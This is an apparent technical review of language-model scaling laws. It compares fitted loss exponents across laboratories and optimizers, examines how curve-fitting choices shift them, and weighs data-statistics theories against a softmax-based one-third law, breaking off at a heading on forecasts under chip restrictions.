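Suppose the refitted Chinchilla law describes well-tuned runs between $10^{18}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, and poor settings raise the total loss by 2 per cent at one end of the range. If the smallest run is poorly tuned, the apparent exponent of the reducible loss rises from 0.178 to 0.184. If the largest run is poorly tuned, it falls to 0.165. The same percentage error changes the exponent more at the large end because less reducible loss remains there. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, a developer would need about 1.7 times the compute to offset the 2 per cent increase.

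Experimenters tune a new optimizer on small models and carry the settings upwards, so the usual risk is that the settings fail at large sizes. Qiu and colleagues deliberately reproduced this failure by tuning each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then scaling the settings in different ways. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept their advantage of about 1.4 when weight decay fell in inverse proportion to width and the learning rate followed a rule, derived for each optimizer, that keeps the size of each layer's changes steady as the network widens. When the settings stayed constant, the advantage rapidly disappeared. Muon's advantage also fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters when its learning rate and weight decay both shrank with width, a rule that suits AdamW. An analyst who saw only those runs could have concluded that Muon has a shallower exponent.

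The opposite error appears in one of Ferbach and colleagues' side experiments. With batches eight times larger than in their main runs, the smallest model received only 1,743 updates, and ADANA did badly at that size. Its advantage rose steeply with scale, partly because this first result was artificially poor. Small models had a similar handicap in the Kaplan study, which Porian and colleagues corrected.

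Slight mistuning could account for the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. If total loss falls with a slope of 0.05, a loss only about 1.2 per cent too high would lower the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.1. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter runs from trends fitted to smaller runs. Qiu and colleagues checked their larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no improvement for any of the optimizers. That check makes their constant multiplier more convincing than the decline, although Wen and colleagues may have tuned AdamW better.

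Qiu and colleagues' results also support the rescaled law, though neither group designed this comparison as a test. If Muon mainly improves the use of data, its best tokens-per-parameter ratio should be lower than AdamW's. The factors that Volkova and colleagues fitted to the Llama models imply a ratio roughly a quarter lower. Qiu and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.4 for Muon, 23 per cent lower than the 9.6 they measured for Adam.

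For language models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters, the optimizer appears to change the level of the loss curve, and any change in the exponent is too small to measure reliably. No language-model experiment has reproduced anything like the near doubling of the exponent between the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon in the random-feature model. Even if none of the decline in Muon's advantage that Wen and colleagues found came from tuning, Muon's exponent would be only about 5 per cent below AdamW's. Over a further thousandfold increase in compute, though, that difference would turn Muon's 1.1-fold advantage into a multiplier of about 0.8, and AdamW would then need less compute to reach the same loss.

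## Do different laboratories find the same exponent?

Total-loss slopes from different laboratories agree closely, at about 0.05. The values of $\gamma$ range from 0.07 to 0.18, but differences in curve-fitting could account for much of that spread. Laboratories usually differ in text, tokenizer, architecture and tuning as well, so comparing their published exponents can't show which difference is responsible. It can still show whether a forecaster can use one laboratory's exponent for another's models.

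### The published laws

Ferbach and colleagues compared optimizers and also surveyed the exponents in earlier work. The table combines their survey with constants from other studies. The table's figures for GPT-3, GPT-4, DeepSeek and DiLoCo (a method for training one model on loosely connected groups of machines) come from the survey, as does the slope for Hoffmann and colleagues. An asterisk marks a value that Ferbach and colleagues read off a graph.

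This section introduces two ladders. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Farseer, a law that the Chinese developer StepFun fitted to about 1,000 models.

| Work | Text | Largest run (FLOP) | What $N$ counts | $E$ fitted? | $a$ | Total-loss slope | $\gamma$ |
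|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (OpenAI, 2020) | WebText2 | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | No embeddings | No | 0.73 | 0.050 | |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Common Crawl | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | No embeddings | No | | 0.048 | |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (DeepMind, 2022) | MassiveText | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | Everything | Yes | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Tested on internal code | Above $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | Undisclosed | Yes | | 0.067* | 0.120* |
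| DeepSeek (2024) | In-house | $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ | Operations per token | No | 0.52 | 0.048* | |
| Hu and colleagues (MiniCPM, 2024) | Five test sets | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | Probably no embeddings | Yes | 0.44 | | 0.13 |
| DiLoCo (2025) | C4, Dolma | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | No embeddings | No | | 0.048 | |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues (Farseer, 2025) | Web, mathematics, code | About $10^{22}$ | No embeddings | Floor is zero | | 0.046 to 0.051 | |
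| Ferbach and colleagues (2026) | FineWeb | $8 \times 10^{20}$ | Everything | Both ways | | 0.048 | 0.074 |

Some entries need a conversion before they are comparable. The DiLoCo study reports that loss falls as $N^{-0.095}$. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is $6N \times 20N = 120N^2$, so the exponent for compute is half as large. MiniCPM's $a$ and $\gamma$ follow from its average $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Farseer's slopes come from minimising its published formula at fixed compute budgets between $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP.

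Since 2022, most estimates of the allocation exponent have been close to one half. Liu and Gore found 0.52 in 323 runs of $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ to $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports 0.56 for spiking models, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, using four budgets between $3 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, its compute-optimal model has 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion training tokens. This is about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, so studies can find similar exponents but different coefficients.

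Fitting choices can still change $a$ by more than it differs between these laboratories. According to the survey, the Gemstones study, which varied the width and depth of its models, obtained values from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on how it fitted the data.

### MiniCPM: similar exponents, a different ratio

A grid of model sizes and token counts normally requires a separate run for every combination, because the learning rate should decay at the end of each run. Hu and colleagues avoided most of this extra training by holding the learning rate constant and lowering it only in about the last 10 per cent of training. One long run can then supply several results, because the experimenter can save the model at 10, 20 and up to 60 tokens per parameter and give each saved copy its own short decay.

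They did this for six model sizes, from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, and measured loss per byte on five held-out texts. On average $\alpha$ was 0.29 and $\beta$ was 0.23, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.13.

The best ratio, however, averaged 192 tokens per parameter, almost ten times Chinchilla's. No saved copy of a model had been trained on much more than 60 tokens per parameter, so the estimated optimum is about three times the highest ratio in the data. Hu and colleagues also made what they call a rough estimate from the published training curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, and their arithmetic gives about 70 to 100. An optimum above Chinchilla's is plausible, but I would put little weight on the figure of 192.

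### Farseer: a data exponent that falls with model size

Li, Zheng and colleagues found a way to estimate the data exponent without knowing the floor. For a model of fixed size, they compared the loss at $D$ tokens with the loss at $\lambda D$ tokens, where $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the floor and the size penalty:

$$L(N,D) - L(N,\lambda D) \approx B(N)\left(1-\lambda^{-A(N)}\right) D^{-A(N)}$$

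On logarithmic axes, the slope of this difference against $D$ is the data exponent $A(N)$ for that model size. If the standard law held, every size would have the same slope. Instead the slope fell as models grew, and Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted

$$A(N) = \exp\left(0.424 - 0.124\,N^{0.123}\right)$$

This gives 0.42 for a model of 200 million parameters, 0.31 for 1 billion and 0.21 for 6.4 billion. In the coupled law that Videau and colleagues fitted to Farseer's runs, the exponent also falls with model size when $k$ is below 1, because the data penalty falls roughly as $D^{-\beta}$ for small models and as $D^{-k\beta}$ for very large ones. If either law is right, the data exponent isn't constant even within one laboratory using one recipe.

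Farseer's formula has nine constants, which makes it flexible but hard to fit. Ordinary regression from more than 30,000 starting points gave errors about ten times as large as those from the step-by-step method. The formula also implies that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would have zero loss, which can't be true because human writing is never fully predictable. It is safer to treat the formula as a description of the measured range.

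*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted both laws to 117 training runs on programming code. The standard law has a loss floor of 0.22 and exponents that imply $a \approx 0.38$ and $\gamma \approx 0.18$, with an average error of 1.03 per cent. Farseer's law has a floor of zero and an average error of 0.82 per cent. The difference in error is small, but the two laws imply very different limits on how far scaling can reduce loss.

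### Why a shared slope of 0.05 proves little

Two laboratories can report the same total-loss slope with different values of $\gamma$ if the reducible shares of their losses differ. Ferbach and colleagues report a slope of 0.048 for their own runs and about 0.05 for Hoffmann and colleagues'. When each fit includes a floor, the exponents are 0.074 and 0.154 respectively. The slopes match because the fitted floors leave about 65 per cent of the loss reducible in the first case and 32 per cent in the second. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily lower an exponent by more than a factor of two. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still leaves it out, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute.

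The slope also depends on the compute range. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the average slope is 0.068 between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP and 0.038 between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$. Laboratories whose models follow this law should therefore report different slopes if they train at different scales, and matching slopes would be evidence against a common law. The survey lists each study's largest run but not its smallest, so we can't tell how many of the matches are between studies that covered different ranges.

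A straight line fits the losses poorly over a wide enough range of compute. The graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report covers about ten orders of magnitude. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted points they had read off it, a straight line (a power law without a floor) explained 96 per cent of the variance, and a power law with a floor explained 99.99 per cent. The fit with a floor gave an exponent of 0.120, which they consider consistent with Chinchilla's. That seems generous, since a thousandfold increase in compute would leave 44 per cent of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.120 and 34 per cent with Chinchilla's 0.155. The GPT-4 losses are also for code, which may have a different exponent from prose.

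The disagreement over $\gamma$ is also uncertain. When Ferbach and colleagues refitted their AdamW runs with different upper limits on the loss floor, the fitted exponent changed with the limit.

| Upper limit on the floor | Fitted floor | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.372 | 0.055 |
| 2.00 | 0.885 | 0.068 |
| 95% of the lowest loss | 1.046 | 0.074 |

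They take this as a sign that a single power law doesn't determine its exponent. There also seems to be a problem with the search. With the limit at 2.00, it could have reached a floor of 1.046 but stopped at 0.885. With the limit at 0.11, it stopped at 0.013, although a higher floor should have fitted better. The optimizer had probably not converged, as in the original Chinchilla fit. The true best-fitting floor could therefore lie above 1.046, in which case the exponent of 0.074 is too low.

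The way compute is counted shifts the exponent by a smaller amount. When the loss floor was fitted as a free parameter, the same AdamW runs gave an exponent of 0.065 when compute left out the embeddings and head, 0.074 when it included the head, and 0.069 under DeepSeek's formula, which leaves out the head but adds the compute used by attention. It is not settled which convention predicts best. When Li, Zheng and colleagues extrapolated to a model of 25.1 billion parameters, leaving the embeddings out of $N$ made the error more than four times smaller than including them. However, the same omission distorted the Kaplan study's allocation exponent.

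Liu and Gore fixed $\gamma$ at one sixth and fitted only the other constants, so their analysis doesn't provide an independent estimate of the exponent. Their fitted curve had a floor of 1.52 and explained 99.5 per cent of the variance, but nearby exponents with different floors might fit the data equally well.

### Borrowing a law from another model family

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) report the broadest direct test of transfer. They collected losses from 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share an architecture and training text and differ only in size and token count. For each family with at least three models, they fitted the standard law to all but the largest model, then used it to predict the largest model's loss.

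All five constants often differed dramatically between model families. This is weaker evidence of different exponents than it sounds, because some families contain few models and a change in one constant can offset a change in another. Choshen and colleagues also found that the two constants within each penalty tend to keep a similar ratio across families, and suggest that the law may have fewer than five degrees of freedom. Ardalani and colleagues saw a related pattern across datasets, but fitting error alone could produce it.

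In a more practical test, Choshen and colleagues predicted losses in other model families by taking $A$ and $\alpha$ from an earlier study and estimating only the remaining constants from each new family. In the open OLMo family, saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 per cent. The borrowed constants worked reasonably well for most families, but not for one with a separate encoder and decoder.

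Borrowed laws did much worse on OPT, Meta's family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. Predictions for the largest model were off by 37 per cent when extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25 per cent from 13 billion, and 15 per cent from 30 billion. Going from 30 billion to 175 billion is a sixfold increase, slightly less than the sevenfold increase for OLMo, so the larger error can't be explained by a longer extrapolation. With a total-loss slope of 0.05, a 15 per cent error in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 16 in compute. Nobody can tell in advance whether a borrowed law will work for a new family.

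Choshen and colleagues say that loss varies between random initializations by up to 4 per cent, and they regard an error of about 4 per cent as the best that a scaling law typically achieves. A 4 per cent error in the loss at the top of a thousandfold range of compute would change the average total-loss slope by about 0.006, and most of the slopes in the survey differ by no more than that. The variation must usually be smaller than 4 per cent, though, because the Farseer fit predicted new runs to within half a per cent.

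### Extrapolation within one laboratory

Scaling laws have a better record when a laboratory predicts the loss of its own models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It didn't publish the fitted constants.

Li, Zheng and colleagues predicted the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model, about four times the size of their next largest, with an error of 0.47 per cent. Across six test points, the average error was 0.50 per cent for Farseer's formula and 2.68 per cent for the standard law. With a slope of 0.05, these average errors correspond to misjudging compute by about 10 per cent and 70 per cent. Extending the fit from models of up to 1.9 billion parameters to models of up to 5.4 billion reduced the error in predicting the loss of 6.4-billion-parameter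 models from 0.6 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used training runs of $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP to forecast its flagship model's benchmark results. Meta first related compute to the model's loss on correct answers, then related that loss to accuracy. The second step drew partly on Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokenizer. Success in that step would support a stable relation between loss and accuracy across training recipes, but it would not show that the exponent relating compute to loss is stable.

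These cases are good evidence that loss changes smoothly while a developer keeps the recipe fixed. They are much weaker evidence about $\gamma$, because a wrong exponent can still predict the right loss if the floor compensates for it. They provide no evidence about whether a different recipe would have the same constants. When Li, Zheng and colleagues switched to a bilingual English and Chinese mixture, they kept the formula but fitted it afresh, and then predicted the loss of 3.2-billion-parameter models to within 0.08 per cent. The form of the law therefore carried over to the new text, but this test doesn't show whether the old exponents would have worked as well.

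### What laboratories do not publish

It is unknown whether any leading developer has published a loss fit for its 2026 models. The survey by Ferbach and colleagues includes none, and its most recent entry for a flagship series is DeepSeek's, from 2024. The table therefore mostly covers older flagships and research models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs.

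The missing results probably aren't a random sample. A developer that found a recipe with a better exponent would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, so public estimates may understate how much exponents vary. Technical reports are also less likely to include failed extrapolations than successful ones, so the record above makes extrapolation look more reliable than it typically is inside a laboratory. Researchers who get 0.03 or 0.09 for a total-loss slope are more likely to suspect a bug than those who get 0.05, and their further tuning may bring published values closer to the expected one.

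These entries also aren't independent tests, because nearly all the studies in the survey used AdamW and many trained on text from the same web crawls. The published work is often hard to compare. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues reviewed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 15 don't explain how they counted parameters or training compute, and only 29 describe how they evaluated their models. Without the underlying losses, no one can convert those exponents to a common definition.

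## What do theories predict about the exponent?

A theory that derives the exponent could show whether it should be the same everywhere, which a comparison of published fits cannot. Such theories fall into two families. In the first, loss follows a power law because the text itself contains one, so changing the training data should change the exponent. In the second, the power law comes from how a network stores information and turns scores into probabilities, so nearly any text should give the same exponent and changing the data should change only the coefficients.

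### Exponents inherited from the data

Sharma and Kaplan trace the exponent to the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Suppose that number is $m$, and a network with $N$ parameters can divide the input space into about $N$ regions and treat each separately. Each region is then about $N^{-1/m}$ wide. If the error shrinks as the $p$-th power of the width, it falls as $N^{-p/m}$, so data that vary in more ways give a smaller exponent. Bahri and colleagues start from a related property, the rate at which variance declines from the data's main directions to its minor ones.

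Other theories derive the exponent from how often items occur in the data. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Hutter showed in 2021 that data following this law produce a power-law learning curve whose exponent depends on the Zipf exponent. Michaud and colleagues applied the idea to the separate skills a model has to learn.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose that the $k$-th most common skill is needed at a share of positions proportional to $k^{-(1+z)}$, and that a model learns the most common skills first. A model with room for $K$ skills fails wherever a rarer one is needed, which happens at a share of positions proportional to $K^{-z}$. If room grows in proportion to parameters, $\alpha = z$. If a skill has to appear a fixed number of times before the model learns it, the rarest skill learned from $D$ tokens satisfies $K^{-(1+z)}D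 = \text{constant}$, so $K$ grows as $D^{1/(1+z)}$ and

$$\beta = \frac{z}{1+z}$$

With $z$ taken from the refitted Chinchilla $\alpha$ of 0.348, the predicted $\beta$ is 0.26, well below the refitted 0.366. This counts less against the general idea than against its simple version, which assumes that every skill takes up the same amount of room and needs the same number of examples.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses word frequencies to derive a law for how error depends on model width. The model predicts each token from the previous one alone, using fixed random embeddings of limited width. The resulting error depends on the width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. However, the model is much simpler than a transformer, which uses more context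 and learns its embeddings. Liu and Gore raise a similar objection to data-based theories in general. They argue that the theories' idealised settings have not been firmly connected to real language-model training, and that predicting an exponent requires first measuring the relevant power law in language.

### Predicting the data exponent from two text statistics

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for training data from two measured properties of a text, without fitting any constants.

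One property is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. For each distance $n$, a matrix records how much more or less often each token follows each other token $n$ places later than it would if the two were independent. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strongest connection at that distance, and it falls roughly as $n^{-r}$.

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Let $H_n$ be the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the next token when the previous $n$ tokens are known. The theory assumes that $H_n$ approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as $n^{-h}$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $r$ and $\gamma$ for $h$, which have other meanings here.)

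A sample of $D$ tokens has random noise of about $D^{-1/2}$ in its pair frequencies. A model can learn to use a token $n$ places back only if the connection at that distance stands out from the noise, so the longest usable context $n^*$ satisfies

$$(n^*)^{-r} \approx D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \propto D^{1/(2r)}$$

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at $n^*$:

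$$L - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-h} \propto D^{-h/(2r)}$$

More text therefore helps mainly by letting the model use longer contexts. If the model is slow to learn from the context it can already use, that slower learning determines the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to behave this way, but in their transformers the loss at short context lengths fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

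They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of their experiments used a GPT-2-style network with about 98 million parameters, and no network had more than about 1 billion. They tuned the training for each amount of text, so that data rather than model size or compute limited the loss. The measured values in the table are 95 per cent intervals from fits to the first five, eight or twelve points of the learning curve.

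| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $h$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $r$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent $h/(2r)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

The match is good, although the TinyStories exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a departure from the prediction once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read. They also tested the mechanism more directly by plotting the loss at each context length $n$. When they multiplied the loss by $n^h$ and divided the amount of text by $n^{2r}$, the curves for different context lengths fell onto a single curve. The exception was a Llama-style model on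 TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with an $r$ of about 0.65, below the measured range.

The estimate of the entropy exponent $h$ depends partly on the models used to measure it. Nobody can count every possible 16-token context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $H_n$ from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave similar values of $h$, which suggests that it describes the text. On WikiText, though, the central estimate of $h$ uses only three context lengths.

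Their exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 are also not directly comparable with the Chinchilla $\beta$ of 0.366. The theory concerns the loss above a floor, but $h$ and the measured data exponents both come from straight-line fits on logarithmic axes with no floor subtracted. The exponents are therefore slopes of total loss, which understate $\beta$. Comparing the predicted and measured exponents is still a fair test of the mechanism, because the slopes should agree if the loss tracks $H_n$ at the longest usable context.

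The theory also does not guarantee one exponent at every scale, even for a single text. The longest usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens. With $r = 0.94$, ten thousand times more text would lengthen it about 130-fold, to several thousand tokens, but the connections in WikiText already decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.

### One third from softmax

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that needs no power law in the data. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, two of the paper's four authors, later based the universality hypothesis on this mechanism.

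A language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. To give one token a probability near one, the model must score it far above all the others. Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to spread the scores further apart. Let $s$ be the spread of the scores and $g$ the gap between the top two when the spread is one, so that the gap at spread $s$ is $sg$. In a context where the top token is almost certain to come next, the loss is about $\ln(1+e^{-sg})$, which is negligible unless $g$ is smaller than about $1/s$. If small gaps of all sizes are about equally common, the share of contexts with a gap that small is proportional to $1/s$, and so is the average loss.

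The gradient with respect to $s$ is the derivative of the loss, so it shrinks as $1/s^2$. Gradient descent then gives

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - E \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

where $\tau$ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far. Liu and colleagues derive the same result more formally, by expanding the loss in powers of $1/s$. The details of the data change the coefficients of the expansion but not its leading power. The result holds only while $s$ is large but still well below the spread that would reproduce the true probabilities. Closer to that point the loss falls exponentially.

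They checked this on a single softmax layer trained to imitate another one with 128 possible outputs. Numerically, the loss fell as $s^{-1.15}$ and the gradient as $s^{-2.26}$, compared with the predicted $s^{-1}$ and $s^{-2}$. The numerical values together imply a time exponent of about 0.35. The loss also followed a one-third law when they gave the inputs power-law structure, added layers, or replaced the task with recognising handwritten digits.

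Liu and Gore report that fits with a free exponent gave 0.31 to 0.37 for four Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The fits are good evidence for the exponent but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the derivation depends on the scores spreading apart, and in the Pythia models the spread stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights instead of their size. They reproduced this in the small model by adding weight decay, but have not derived the exponent for that case.

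### From one third to one sixth

The Chinchilla law relates loss to the number of training tokens, $D$, while the theory relates it to training time, $\tau$. If a model sees each token once, and the learning rate and batch size do not depend on the length of the run, then $D$ is proportional to $\tau$ and $\beta$ is one third. In practice, developers use larger batches for longer runs. Liu and Gore assume that the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, which makes $D$ grow somewhat faster than $\tau$. If the batch size grew as $D^{0.4}$, for example, $\beta$ would be about 0.27 even with a time exponent of exactly one third. They regard this as a matter of tuning and treat $D \propto \tau$ as the ideal, but it means that a training recipe could change the measured exponent without contradicting the theory.

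The model-size exponent comes from separate laws for width and depth. A network of width $d$ represents many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions overlap. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, and this overlap adds a loss proportional to $1/d$. Feature frequencies affect the coefficient of this loss but, in a wide range of cases, not the exponent of $d$.

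The claim about depth is that a transformer's layers do similar work and make partly independent errors. Averaging $l$ independent errors gives a mean squared error that falls as $1/l$. If the layers instead approximated one smooth transformation in $l$ small steps, the loss would fall as $1/l^3$. Liu and Gore cite evidence for averaging. The $1/l^3$ law would raise $\gamma$ from 0.167 to 0.188.

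Together the three laws give

$$L = E + \frac{W}{d} + \frac{V}{l} + \frac{B}{D^{1/3}}$$

with $N \approx 12\,d^2 l$ for large models. At a fixed $N$, the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term:

$$\frac{W}{d} = \frac{2V}{l} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d}{l} = \frac{W}{2V}$$

The best ratio of width to depth is constant, so $d$ and $l$ both grow as $N^{1/3}$ and both penalties fall as $N^{-1/3}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1/3$, the formulas for compute-optimal training give

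$$a = \frac{1/3}{2/3} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1/9}{2/3} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Even if the exponents are universal, models can differ greatly in practice, because the best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the coefficients. Liu and Gore estimate this ratio at about 60 for Pythia and 21 for Farseer. Even for one set of runs, the estimate depends on the form of the fit. For the Chinchilla runs, their fit with separate width and depth terms gives 36, while the constants from their fit with a single size term imply 24.

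### Testing one sixth on existing runs

A $\gamma$ of 0.167 lies between the original Chinchilla value of 0.155 and the refitted value of 0.178. It differs from the refitted value by only one to two of that value's standard errors. Liu and Gore fix the exponents in advance in their main fits, but they also report fits with free exponents. In the table, both values of $\gamma$ and the Chinchilla model-size exponent follow from the other fitted exponents.

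| Exponent | Predicted | Chinchilla, 235 of 245 runs | Farseer, 324 of 404 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | |
| Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | |
| Model size $\alpha$ | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Data $\beta$ | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Loss $\gamma$ | 0.167 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

(Farseer's designers always increased width and depth in proportion, so its runs cannot separate the two.)

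These values are close to the predictions, but the choice of runs favours agreement. Liu and Gore left out the ten Chinchilla runs trained on the least text and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, on the grounds that undertrained models have not yet reached the regime the theory describes. They chose each cutoff to minimise the standard errors in a fit with the exponents already fixed at the predicted values. That procedure tends to keep the runs that agree with the prediction.

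Excluding runs could lower the fitted $\beta$ substantially. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fits to the same Chinchilla data, $\beta$ was 0.45 with all 245 runs and 0.37 without five outliers. Liu and Gore removed ten runs and got 0.34. The fitting methods and exclusion rules differ, so the exclusions may not explain the whole decline.

Farseer poses a more serious problem because its developers found that the data exponent falls as models grow, so a value near one third could be an average over model sizes. This decline continues up to the largest models in the grid, whereas Liu and Gore regard interactions between the terms as small corrections that matter less in large, well-trained models. Videau and colleagues' coupled law, which allows for such an interaction, gives a $\gamma$ of only 0.07 on the Farseer runs.

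The Chinchilla data are compatible with an exponent of one sixth but do not establish it, because the fitted exponent changes easily with a different loss floor or formula. An allocation exponent near one half adds little evidence for one sixth, because it requires only that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be nearly equal.

### How each side explains the other's evidence

The two families of theories differ more on the role of data than on the role of architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues also suggest that a broad class of deep networks shares the same exponents and differs only in coefficients, but in their theory those exponents depend on the dataset.

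Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. They place Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 in the early stage.

A simpler explanation is that the fits omit the loss floor. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why Kaplan and colleagues found a data exponent of only 0.095, and it also applies to TinyStories and WikiText. With a true $\beta$ of one third, the two texts would produce the slopes measured over the first eight points if 54 and 46 per cent of their loss were reducible. The difference between them therefore does not refute a universal exponent, even though the measured intervals do not overlap. But the missing floor does not explain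 why the two text statistics predicted both slopes so well.

Data-based theories have gained evidence from larger models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. Most of a token's improvement came in one fairly sudden drop, and its timing varied widely between tokens. Fewer tokens were learned as training went on, roughly following a power law. Using only the distribution of these times and one average shape for the drop, Wang and colleagues closely reproduced the rate at which total loss fell.

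This shows how the smooth curve is built up, but not why the learning times have the distribution they do. The times come from the same loss curves they are meant to explain. Softmax could also produce a long tail of learning times. In the near-tie argument above, the model masters a context with gap $g$ when $s$ reaches about $1/g$, which takes a time proportional to $g^{-3}$, so the closest ties take extremely long. The order in which tokens were learned is better evidence for the data-based view. Rare tokens, and tokens that were predictable only from a long context, were learned later on average, as one would expect from the frequency theories and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory.

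Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. Its loss fell almost linearly, with no clear power law. Each expression has exactly one correct answer, so the target distribution is as peaked as possible, but that alone is apparently not enough to produce the one-third law. Softmax becomes the bottleneck only after a model can roughly identify the right answer, and this model spent most of its training learning the arithmetic. For language models, the disagreement is therefore partly about whether they mostly learn new regularities late in training or mostly become more confident about those they have already learned.

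### An experiment that would separate the theories

A direct test would use two large natural text collections with clearly different ratios $h/(2r)$. The experimenter would first measure $h$ and $r$ for each collection, then train a ladder of models on each with the same tokenizer, architecture and tuning procedure, showing each token only once. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts that $\beta$ will differ between the collections, and which one will have the larger value. Liu and Gore's theory predicts that $\beta$ will be one third for both, with different coefficients and floors.

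The effect should be large enough to detect. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the data penalty at 1 billion tokens is about 1.06 nats. It would fall to 0.23 nats by 100 billion tokens if $\beta$ were one third, and to 0.34 nats if $\beta$ were one quarter. Each collection has its own loss floor, which could hide much of that difference in an ordinary fit. Subtracting the losses of one model size at $D$ and $\sqrt{2}D$ tokens, as Farseer's developers did, would cancel the floor.

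Training on repeated text is another way to test the theories. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, further passes over the same text cannot reveal connections that the sample is too small to show. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited more by the number of updates than by the supply of unique text, so further passes should keep lowering the loss. But they require the text to be large and varied enough already, and they give no figure for "enough", so their theory would not be refuted if the loss stopped falling.

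Nobody appears to have published the two-collection experiment at scale. The QualityPajama study is the closest in size, but it did not compare its exponents with predictions from these text statistics, and its fitted floors often fell to zero. Wang and colleagues changed the data mixture and the tokenizer for a 19-million-parameter model, but they reported only how well their reconstruction matched the loss curve, not the exponents. Liu and Gore list controlled changes to the data as future work.

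## What does this mean for forecasts when chips are restricted?

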